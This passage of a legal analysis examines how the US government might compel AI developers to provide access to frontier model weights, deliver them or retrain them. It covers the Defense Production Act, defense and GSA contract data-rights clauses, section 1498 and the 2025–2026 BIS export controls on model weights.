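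Google offers a version of its Gemini models that runs on servers in a customer's own building. An agency could place a rated order for that version, and Google could hardly claim that it doesn't supply it. But the agency would be entitled only to the product Google sells. If that product prevents customers from extracting the weights, the order would not entitle the agency to a file it could copy and modify.

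OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025. The government might argue that OpenAI therefore supplies weights, while OpenAI would argue that it supplies only those two models' weights. Commerce's rules give OpenAI some support because they treat a "minor variation in size or design" as part of the same order. This implies that a major difference creates a new order, and a frontier model differs greatly from a small open-weight model.

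A supplier that has sold some of an item must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in the past two years. This limit protects a factory from having to hand over most of its output. It would not protect an AI developer in the same way, because the government needs only one copy of the weights, and a developer that had sold a single copy might have to supply another to the government.

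Commerce could still direct a developer to accept an order for weights it had never supplied. The dispute would then be about the statute, and the government would rely on the words "capable of their performance". A developer is plainly capable of copying a file it has already made, whereas a car factory ordered to make ventilators has to find new tools and parts.

The developer would instead emphasise that Congress let the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to move defense orders ahead of other orders for the same thing. If nobody can order the weights, there are no other orders for the Pentagon's to move ahead of. The developer could also argue that Congress once gave presidents a separate power to requisition property and let it lapse, so courts should not read Title I as a replacement.

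Baker notes that some agencies, including Homeland Security and FEMA, read the Act broadly, as letting officials make a company accept orders for products outside its normal range. He thinks that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", a view that helps the developer. Commerce's default rule also supports the narrower reading, but Commerce can override the rule, which suggests that it has not given up the broader one.

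A developer that sells only access to its model therefore has a strong ground for refusing an ordinary rated order for the weights. Its grounds for refusing a direct order from Commerce are less certain, though it could argue that Baker's objection applies to anything a company does not sell. A judge might object less to an order for something that already exists than to one requiring new production, but might also recognize that the developer would lose control of its most valuable asset if it handed over the weights.

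The price of the weights would also be hard to set. For hosted access, the parties can look at what other customers pay, but a developer that has never sold its weights has no comparable orders. The Act does not authorise price controls without separate approval from Congress. If the parties could not agree on a price, the developer might have to deliver the weights and sue for compensation.

### Retraining the model

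An agency that had a model's weights could try to remove the safety restrictions itself, since the further training this requires usually takes far less computing power than the original training. An agency without the weights might order the developer to do the work.

The government's textual argument begins with the definition of services, which includes effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. The president could designate frontier AI as a critical technology, and officials could then describe retraining as development. They could also point out that some developers already perform retraining as a service when they sell fine-tuning, which is further training to suit a customer.

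The developer would argue that the retrained model does not exist and that it has never supplied a similar one. Even if it sells fine-tuning, it may not sell fine-tuning that removes safety restrictions. Its ground for refusing an order for "an item not supplied" is strongest here, and Baker's objection to compelling new products applies directly. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does.

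He compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government sought authority that Congress "chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. The DPA expressly authorises some compulsion, so the Pentagon would have a better legal basis than the FBI did. The comparison still suggests that judges may hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product.

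Title I lets the government order a company to perform work, but it excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to order individual researchers to stay in their jobs. If the people who knew how to retrain the model resigned, the company might be unable to comply on time.

The government cannot use Title I to require a private company to assist in any way with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a designee of cabinet rank, authorises it. An order to remove every safeguard from a model might fall within that limit if the model would then help a military user design a nerve agent. The developer could also object that forced retraining was compelled speech.

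### The major-questions argument

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs as a recent example. A developer could argue that when Congress let the president put defense orders first, it did not clearly authorise him to obtain a frontier model's weights or redesign the model.

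The allocation power has long been neglected, which would help that argument, because judges tend to be suspicious when officials claim a sweeping new use for an old statute. The government could reply that presidents of both parties have often used the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries. But subsidies go to companies that want them, so they are weak evidence of a power to compel companies that object.

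The government's best reply, which Rozenshtein gives, is that the DPA is openly a statute for directing the economy and that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion in it. A judge could not treat the power to give orders to private companies as something officials had invented. The government might add that one order to one developer is not a major question, but that would be hard to defend if the order established that any frontier developer had to surrender its weights.

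The reply is strongest for priority access, which the text describes almost exactly. It is less convincing for delivery of the weights and weakest for retraining. Rozenshtein argues more generally that an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

Bullock expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest, because refusal risks criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. That would work reasonably well for hosted access, which the developer could cut off again if it won, but poorly for weights, because the developer could never be sure that officials had deleted every copy. A developer ordered to hand over weights would need to go to court before delivering them, and the 10 or 15 working days allowed for answering a rated order would usually give it enough time.

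### Whether the Act is still in force

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force as of 5 December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Phillips (2026) reported the December deadline for Fox News in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, soon after Trump said that the DPA and other existing laws were enough to deal with threats from AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested those laws against frontier models.

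The government has kept using the Act since September's temporary spending law extended it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports that on 8 October Trump announced plans to provide up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which covers financial support for industry.

Another short extension is quite possible. The September law passed the House 370 to 48, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed several possible outcomes for the spending deadline, including another temporary law lasting until January or March 2027, and warned that a partial government shutdown remained possible.

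If Title I did lapse, the president would keep a separate power over energy supplies, which Congress made permanent in 1975, but that power would not help him obtain a model. Commerce could also continue to issue some rated orders under older statutes, including a 1948 law that lets the president seize the facilities of companies that refuse military orders. After the DPA lapsed in October 1990, President George H. W. Bush delegated these older powers to Commerce in January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War began.

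The 1948 statute covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces and does not mention services. Hosted access is the easiest thing to order under Title I but would be harder to obtain under the 1948 statute, so the Pentagon would have a new reason to argue that a weights file is an article.

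## Weights as software or technical data under government contracts

The government may not need legal compulsion to get weights from a developer that already works for it. Some federal contracts let an agency order extra deliveries, even years after signing, and a developer that agreed to such a term would have difficulty arguing that the order is a seizure or a taking. The agency's ordering rights depend on the contract's categories. Defense contracts divide most technical deliverables into computer software and technical data, and it is unsettled which category covers model weights.

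### The defense definitions

The Defense Department takes its standard contract terms from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). One clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), defines a computer program as a "set of instructions, rules, or routines" that can make a computer perform an operation. "Computer software" is broader and includes programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced, recreated, or recompiled". The clause defines a "computer database" as a "collection of recorded data in a form capable of being processed by a computer". A companion clause, *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), defines technical data as "recorded information" in any form that is "of a scientific or technical nature".

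Software cannot be a database or technical data under these definitions, but the clauses give no test for classifying a file that seems to be both software and one of the other two.

On its face, a weights file is a database, because it holds recorded numbers that do nothing until separate code loads them. If weights are a database and not software, they are probably technical data too, since they are recorded technical information.

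The argument for classifying weights as software is that most of what a large language model can do depends on them, since the code that runs it is fairly short and differs little between rival models. An engineer with all the code but no weights could not reproduce the model, which makes the weights "related material". One could also describe the model as a very long formula with the weights as its coefficients. Software is probably the better classification, because weights determine what the computer produces, whereas a parts catalogue only supplies facts for a program to look up. No court appears to have decided the question.

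The drafters were not thinking of trained models. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights in technical data* (2002) reprints a clause from November 1995 with nearly the same definitions. DoD has since rewritten this part of its rules in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026), which contracting officers have had to use since 1 February. It keeps the old definitions of software and technical data, and neither mentions models. The export rules define software and technology differently, so classifying weights under DFARS would not settle how those rules treat them.

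### Delivery, licences and funding

A contract's data-rights clauses govern what officials may do with a file they receive, but don't by themselves oblige the developer to deliver it. DoD tells contracting officers to acquire only the data and software an agency needs, to specify each item the contractor must deliver and, where practicable, to price it separately. If a contract for hosted access doesn't list the weights, DoD normally has no right to them.

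If the developer must deliver the weights, the next issue is whether they are commercial software. Software is commercial if it was developed or is regularly used for non-governmental purposes and the seller has sold, leased, licensed or offered it to the public. The Pentagon generally buys such software under the seller's usual licence, unless the licence conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. A developer would want this treatment because it could then rely on its own limits on copying and use.

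Closed weights are hard to classify because the developer has never offered the file to anyone. The government could argue that the file is therefore not commercial software. The developer would reply that the army is getting the same model that every other customer uses, only running on a different computer.

For software and data that are not commercial, the standard licence depends mainly on who paid for development.

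| Who paid | If weights are software | If weights are technical data |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Restricted rights: use on one computer at a time, with backup copies | Limited rights: use within the government, but not for manufacture |
| Both | Government purpose rights for five years, then unlimited rights | The same |
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Unlimited rights |

The category matters most when the developer paid for all of the development. The government then gets restricted rights in software, which means that only one terminal or central processing unit may access a program unless the contract permits more. An agency could hardly use a frontier model on those terms, since the model needs many processors and may have thousands of users. The limited rights that the government gets in technical data have no such restriction. A developer would therefore prefer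 to call its weights software, while the agency would prefer to call them technical data.

Under government purpose rights, officials could give the weights to another contractor, even a rival AI company, to run or modify for government work. The recipient would have to accept confidentiality terms and could not use the weights commercially. Unlimited rights let the government disclose the weights to anyone for any purpose, which could end their secrecy. In every case the licence is non-exclusive, and the developer keeps any rights it has not granted.

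A developer can also lose protection through poor paperwork. Under *Rights in Technical Data*, it must list the data it wants to restrict and mark them with an approved notice. If it delivers technical data without the notice, the government presumes it has unlimited rights. The developer has six months to ask permission to add the notice, and must show that the omission was inadvertent.

Some AI purchases fall outside these rules. DoD excludes software bought through the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA). The Pentagon's $200 million agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 was an "other transaction", a type of agreement to which DFARS does not automatically apply and in which the parties negotiate their own terms on data and software.

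### Deferred ordering

Contracting officers sometimes suspect that they will need more data than they can specify at the start. In that case, the DFARS clause *Deferred Ordering of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988) lets the government order "any technical data or computer software generated in the performance of this contract" or of a subcontract. The government can place the order while the work continues and for three years after it accepts the last of the other deliverables or the contract ends.

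The developer cannot defeat such an order by showing that weights are technical data and not software, because the clause covers both. The government pays only for converting the material into the required form, reproducing it and delivering it, not for the file's market value. For a two-terabyte file, those steps might cost very little.

The clause covers only material "generated" under the contract, which DFARS defines as "first created in the performance of this contract". It excludes a model that the developer trained earlier for its commercial customers, even if the army has used it every day under the contract. Deferred delivery is a separate arrangement for items the contract has already identified. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives the government two years to call for technical data of that kind.

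Deferred ordering binds a developer only if its contract contains the clause. The Pentagon also renumbered some of its data clauses in the 2026 rewrite, so lawyers on both sides would have to start with the contract's text.

### A commercial model fine-tuned for the army

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion of its own money training a base model. The army then pays it $5 million to fine-tune the model on maintenance manuals. The contract requires hosted access to the tuned model, does not list weights as a deliverable, and includes the deferred-ordering clause. A year after the work ends, the army orders "all weights".

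The government cannot get the original base weights under the clause, because the developer created them before the contract. Its claim to the fine-tuned weights depends on how the engineers did the work.

The developer may have left the base model unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model's behaviour. An adapter with one billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes, a thousandth the size of the base file. The developer first created the adapter under the contract, so the army can order it. But the adapter is useless without the base model, which the army would still have to use through the developer's service.

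The engineers may instead have adjusted all trillion parameters. The army would then say that the developer generated a complete new file under the contract. If the army wins, it gets a working model that contains nearly everything the developer spent $1 billion to create.

The developer would answer that the contract produced only the changes. With ordinary software, the developer could separate the new modules from the old ones and deliver only the new. Full fine-tuning doesn't allow this, because it makes a small adjustment to every number in the file. The developer could subtract the old file from the new one and offer the army the differences, but these would again be useless without the base model. The text favours the army, since the new file did not exist before the contract, but a judge might hesitate to let a $5 million contract entitle the army to a $1 billion model.

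Funding raises a similar problem once the army has the file. The army paid about half of one percent of the total cost, but the definition of mixed funding has no minimum share. If a court treated the fine-tuned model as one item, the army would have government purpose rights for five years and unlimited rights after that. The developer could cite the instruction in *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* that the source of funding be determined "at the lowest practicable level". If the court followed it, the army would have unlimited rights in an adapter but no new rights in the base model. It is hard to identify a lower level in a fully fine-tuned file.

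The developer might do better to argue that the fine-tuned model is still commercial software. The definition includes software that needs only a "minor modification" to meet the government's requirements, and a modification is minor if it is "of the type customarily provided in the commercial marketplace". Several developers sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers. If the argument succeeds, the developer's commercial licence would normally govern use of the file.

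That argument is weaker if weights are technical data. The commercial data clause covers only the parts of a commercial product that the developer paid for entirely. *Rights in Technical Data* governs any part developed "in any part at Government expense", so the army's $5 million could bring the fine-tuned weights under the government's standard licence even though the product is commercial.

### Patents, copyright and section 1498

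The government has another way to use technology without the owner's permission. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, if the government uses a patented invention or infringes a copyright, the owner can sue it in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The same rule protects a contractor that acts for the government with its authorisation or consent.

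If a developer has patented a training method, the Pentagon could still hire a rival to train a military model with it. The developer could claim money from the government but could not stop the rival. Patents are public, so the Pentagon could learn how the method works without the developer's help.

Weights are different because outsiders cannot use them without first getting the file. Section 1498 gives the owner a remedy when the government uses protected work, but it does not require anyone to hand over a secret, so an agency could not cite it to demand a password or a copy. The section does not cover trade secrets, so their owner has to rely on a contract, the takings clause or another law.

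Section 1498 could still matter after an agency has obtained a copy of the weights, for example if officials receive them for testing and then install them for everyday work. If copyright protects the weights, the section would probably limit the developer's copyright claim to money. If copyright doesn't protect them, as many lawyers suspect, the section's copyright provision would not apply. Either way, the developer could argue that officials had broken the terms on which they received the weights.

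### GSA's new AI clause

GSA, which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 writing standard terms for buying AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, would have let the government use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the terms Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon in February. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing requests based on the developer's discretionary policies. But in its only mention of weights by name, it added that this did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

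The March draft affected weights more through its rules on custom work. The government would own each "Custom Development", which included changes to models from training or fine-tuning, while the developer kept its base models. At the end of the contract, the developer would have to delete the custom developments from all its systems and certify the deletion. If the agency had already obtained a copy of a fine-tuned model, it would then have exclusive custody of that model. The draft did not clearly require the developer to deliver a copy, though an agency could argue that ownership entitled it to one.

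GSA published a narrower draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of the contract and exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, welcomed GSA's clarification that companies keep the intellectual property in weights they develop before and independently of a government contract.

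The June draft still reserved custom models for the government's "exclusive use". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) and asked GSA to let contractors keep using what they had developed. The objection has some force because, under the defense clauses, the government gets only a non-exclusive licence even when it pays for all the development. GSA was therefore proposing to take more than the Pentagon normally does.

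GSA issued the final text of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which remains policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. GSA promised a public comment period but had set no dates for the rulemaking by early October. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) reported that GSA planned to include it in a November update of its schedule contracts.

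The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The government owns custom developments created specifically for it, and contractors keep their underlying models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The base weights of a commercial model therefore stay with the developer.

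Fine-tuned weights are harder to classify. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes a new provision under which the government does not acquire ownership of a contractor's existing commercial materials, including models, when the contractor uses or enhances them for the contract. A developer could call a fully fine-tuned model an enhanced version of its existing product, while the agency could call it a custom development, especially if the developer trained it on government data. An adapter made only for the agency looks much more like a custom development.

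An agency that owned a custom model would still be arguing about whether the developer had to deliver it. An agency that expects to want the fine-tuned file would do better to list it as a deliverable, with a price, before the contract is signed.

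## Weights as export-controlled technology under the January 2025 rule

Export controls also sort technical files into categories, but they do so to decide who may receive each file. BIS applies these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). From January 2025 to November 2026, the EAR explicitly listed the weights of the most advanced closed models as a kind of technology. Two days before developers had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the listing, and it has since removed it. The listing is still the most direct statement by a federal agency of what weights are, and BIS could bring it back.

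### Technology or software

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines software as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. It defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. This information can take almost any form, including drawings, formulae, tables and speech.

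Weights do not fit neatly under the definition of either software or technology. They are not instructions, so it is hard to call them a program. They are information, but they are part of the machine, unlike a blueprint, which helps someone make or run one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes AI models as "software programs" in its preamble, yet lists their weights as technology. These positions are consistent if the whole model is the program and the weights are information someone needs to operate it.

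BIS gave weights the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software entries have a D instead. The EAR control exports of both, so the letter made little difference to shipments abroad. It mattered more inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's own country. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

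By putting weights in group E instead of group D, BIS prevented developers from arguing that weights are closer to object code than to source code. Developers could have pointed out that people write and read source code but nobody writes or reads weights. If that argument had succeeded, their foreign engineers in California could have handled the file without a licence.

### What the entry covered

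The entry covered a model's weights but not necessarily its architecture or code. BIS reasoned that developers often publish architectures and code, and that competitors can reverse-engineer them more easily than they can train new weights.

4E091 covered a closed model if its developer had trained it with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the total, and BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model had reached the threshold.

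BIS excluded open weights from the controls. It also excluded closed models built from open ones if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. A company that started from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could add another 2 × 10^25, keep the resulting model private, and export it without a licence.

According to AGORA's copy of the rule, 4E091 also did not control a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If matching that published model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been outside the entry, even if a more efficient training method had made it the better of the two. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model qualified for the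 exclusion.

This exclusion let foreign companies narrow the American control by publishing weights. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026, US government evaluators judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If training the American model had taken less computing than would be needed to match GLM-5.2, the release of GLM-5.2 would have removed the American model's weights from the entry.

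Weights that the rule still covered needed a licence for export to any country. BIS would presumptively deny applications for end users headquartered outside the United States and 18 other places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, many companies from those 19 places needed no licence if they stored the weights securely.

The rule also covered some weights made abroad. A foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to things that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. The version for weights applied when a "complete plant" outside the United States, or a major component of one, produced them and was itself a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip. A French company that trained a large enough model in France on Nvidia's best chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian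 customer.

BIS had borrowed that wording from rules about factories, treating the data centre as the plant and the weights as its product. A developer resisting the seizure of its data centre under the defense-order statute might cite this comparison to argue that the weights are not part of the data centre, just as a factory's products are not part of the factory. A court would not have to read the two laws the same way.

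### A model just above the threshold

Suppose an American developer trains a one-trillion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter for each token, so training the base model takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^25, operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. The developer then uses another 6 × 10^24 operations to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. This brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers the finished weights unless an open model is good enough to exclude them.

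| What the developer does with the finished weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Stores them in its own data centre in Germany | No licence, if the centre meets the security conditions |
| Stores them in an American cloud company's data centre in Brazil | No licence, on the same conditions |
| Sends them to a Brazilian company | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Shows them to a permanent employee in California who is an Indian citizen | No licence, because the rule exempted such staff |
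| Shows them to an Indian consultant in California for three months | Licence probably required, as a deemed export |
| Lets a Brazilian customer send prompts to the model in Virginia | No licence, because the weights do not move |

The developer could have sent the base weights to the Brazilian company without a 4E091 licence, because they were below the threshold. The Brazilian company could then have done the last six percent of the training itself. If it used controlled chips, its finished weights would also have come under the EAR and it would have needed a licence to pass them on, but it would already have had the model.

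### Security conditions, records and staff

The listing gave BIS several ways to supervise weights without obtaining them. BIS could attach conditions to a licence. Licences would normally have lasted four years, longer than most frontier models stay competitive. The exception for trusted companies had its own detailed conditions, most of them taken from federal standards for sensitive cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year and make the certification available to BIS.

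The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the model. If the approved rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, outsiders could have access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for sending prompts. Extracting a two-terabyte file in six months requires a rate of about 127 kilobytes (one megabit) per second, slower than most home internet connections.

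Staff with unescorted access needed vetting, and operators were supposed to exclude people who had worked for the government or armed forces of China or another country under a US arms embargo. The deemed-export rule mattered more for the developer's own workforce. The exemption for permanent staff covered companies headquartered in the 19 listed places, so most foreign engineers at American developers could have continued working as before. Short-term contractors and visiting researchers could not have relied on the exemption.

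Exporters must generally keep records for five years under the EAR, and BIS expected those records to include transfers under the new exception. Its strongest audit terms applied only to validated end users, data-centre companies that it had approved in advance to receive advanced chips. These companies had to cooperate with audits of their records and facilities. A developer that held a licence for weights but was not a validated end user would have had to do the same only if BIS required it in the licence.

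### Foreign-investment review

Listing weights also affected who could invest in a developer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Its rules define "critical technologies" to include items that BIS controls for certain reasons, including regional stability, which was the reason BIS gave for controlling 4E091. A developer of covered weights was therefore working with critical technology even if it never exported the weights.

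CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. If the business develops critical technology, CFIUS can also review smaller investments that come with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. These investors must generally notify CFIUS at least 30 days before the deal closes if exporting the technology to them would require a licence, and most licence exceptions do not remove this duty.

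Because 4E091 required a licence for every country, a Japanese fund taking a board seat at a frontier developer would probably have had to notify CFIUS. This was so even though the developer could have sent weights to a secure data centre in Japan without a licence. Investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand can qualify for an exemption from the notification rule. Other investors who fail to notify CFIUS when required risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

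CFIUS can require the parties to accept security terms, such as barring the investor's staff from the weights and paying for an outside monitor. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell. These powers apply only when there is a foreign investment, and they let the government keep weights from the investor but not take a copy itself.

CFIUS keeps much of this authority without 4E091. It can still review deals that give a foreigner control, and a developer may come under the rules on smaller investments for another reason, such as holding sensitive personal data on more than a million people. The statute behind CFIUS is part of the DPA, but Congress exempted it from the Act's expiry date.

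### Whether a licence could require access

The January 2025 rule did not require developers to deliver weights to the government. Export licence rules forbid transfers, with some exceptions. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and showed them only to Americans and permanent staff would not have needed a licence. BIS could still have investigated that developer, but only under its separate investigative powers.

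A developer that did need a licence would have been in a weaker position, because BIS could set conditions on the licence. BIS has since set demanding conditions on chip licences. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), sellers of certain chips to China must limit shipments there to half of what they ship to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that exporters must meet security and testing criteria. A later draft rule would have required some foreign buyers to allow on-site inspections by American officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

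By analogy with the chip conditions, BIS could probably have required a developer to let officials test a model before exporting its weights, because the results would bear directly on whether the export was safe. It could also have asked to inspect the foreign data centre. A condition that the developer hand over a copy for the government's general use would be much harder to justify, because the copy would not make the export safer and none of the chip conditions requires a seller to give the government free chips.

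The developer could also have objected that the export-control statute forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application, since a copy of a frontier model looks like a very large fee paid in kind. It could have cited *Horne* to argue that it should not have to surrender property for permission to sell, and the government would have answered with the registration terms in *Monsanto*. But because the statute limits judicial review of licensing decisions, the developer might have struggled to get a court to hear any of these arguments.

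The more practical limit on BIS was that developers had little need for a licence. They could serve most foreign customers from American data centres without exporting weights, and the exception covered secure data centres in much of the world. BIS would have had real leverage only over a developer that wanted to give its weights to a foreign company outside the 19 listed places, or to employ many short-term foreign contractors. A developer that disliked a condition could usually have withdrawn its application and kept the weights in the United States.

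### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

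The promised notice took 18 months. The department sent a draft replacement on chip exports to other agencies in late February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes an official who called all earlier discussions of the draft "preliminary". In August, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still contained the exception for weights, under the heading *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

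A BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the 2025 rule and removed ECCN 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the exception for trusted companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS did not replace these with any new control on weights. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so it could still revise the new rule.

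### What an unenforced entry meant

For those 18 months, 4E091 remained a legal requirement, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the audit office of Congress, whether that promise was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. On 12 May 2026 GAO decided that it was, because it suspended licensing duties for everyone the 2025 rule covered. BIS had not sent it to Congress. GAO cannot make an agency enforce a requirement, and BIS kept its non-enforcement policy.

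The law firm Pillsbury warned at the time that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect and that the government generally has five years to bring an export-control case. It also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from dealing with an item when they know it was exported illegally. If a developer sent covered weights to a Brazilian company in September 2025, a later administration could in principle bring a case until September 2030. A cloud host that stored the weights knowing of the illegal export could also be liable.

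Removing the entry did not necessarily end liability for such violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price regulation that officials had since revoked. But the developer would have a strong defence under *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), in which the Court let a company try to show that the responsible agency had misled it about what the law required. A public announcement that BIS would not enforce the rule is unusually good evidence of being misled in this way.

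Foreign investors had less protection. Kessler's instruction bound BIS officials but not CFIUS, and the notification rule depends on whether a licence "would be required", regardless of enforcement. An investor that took a board seat at a frontier developer during those months without notifying CFIUS might therefore have broken the rule. It could reply that BIS, which decides when exporters need licences, had said publicly that they did not need this one.

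### Controls that remain

Without 4E091, closed weights in the United States are probably EAR99, the label for items that the EAR cover but do not list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence. They still need one for embargoed countries such as Cuba and North Korea, for companies on the Entity List (a register of foreign parties that BIS considers a security risk), and for some military-intelligence users and weapons programmes. A developer would therefore still need a licence to send its weights to a listed Chinese company. Weights that a foreign company trains abroad are again largely outside the EAR.

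BIS keeps its investigative powers and can still impose licence requirements by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. It could also list weights again quickly, because the export-control statute exempts it from the usual duty to seek comments before issuing a rule. The State Department's munitions rules are separate.

The November rule restricts some uses of models by controlling the chips that run them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts indirect service, such as when a data centre's customer provides AI models to a Chinese company. An American developer that rents servers in Malaysia could therefore create a licensing problem for its chip supplier by serving Chinese customers from there. BIS had previously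 advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a developer or data centre might argue that the new control exceeds BIS's authority.

### Published weights

These EAR controls do not apply to weights that a developer has published. The EAR exclude unclassified technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify. The exclusion therefore applies whether weights are classed as technology or software.

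The terms of an open-weight licence can affect whether the exclusion applies. If anyone may download a model but nobody may pass it on, the developer has restricted further dissemination and may lose the exclusion. A model whose licence bans only certain uses, such as making weapons, is more likely to qualify, though a strict reading could rule it out if users must also impose the same ban on anyone they give the file to. A private, fine-tuned version of an open model is a separate file, and the exclusion does not cover it until someone publishes it.

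It is less clear whether the exclusion covers closed weights that a thief posts online. The exclusion does not expressly depend on who made the file public, so a company that downloaded the weights could argue that the EAR no longer applied to them. By contrast, BIS's 2025 security guidelines for data centres exempted only "intentional publication" of weights.

The exclusion for published weights gave developers a way around the January 2025 rule. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian company could have published them online for anyone to download. Few would have given up a frontier model's commercial value to do so, but the option limited how much pressure BIS could put on a developer that cared more about access than revenue.

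BIS wrote the exclusion for published material into its regulations and has narrowed it before. Certain files for making firearms on 3D printers stay under the EAR even when published. So does some encryption software, unless its source code is public and the publisher has met any duty to notify the government. BIS could try to add frontier weights to these exceptions, but a developer would argue that the government was restricting speech.

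## The June 2026 order requiring a licence for two named models

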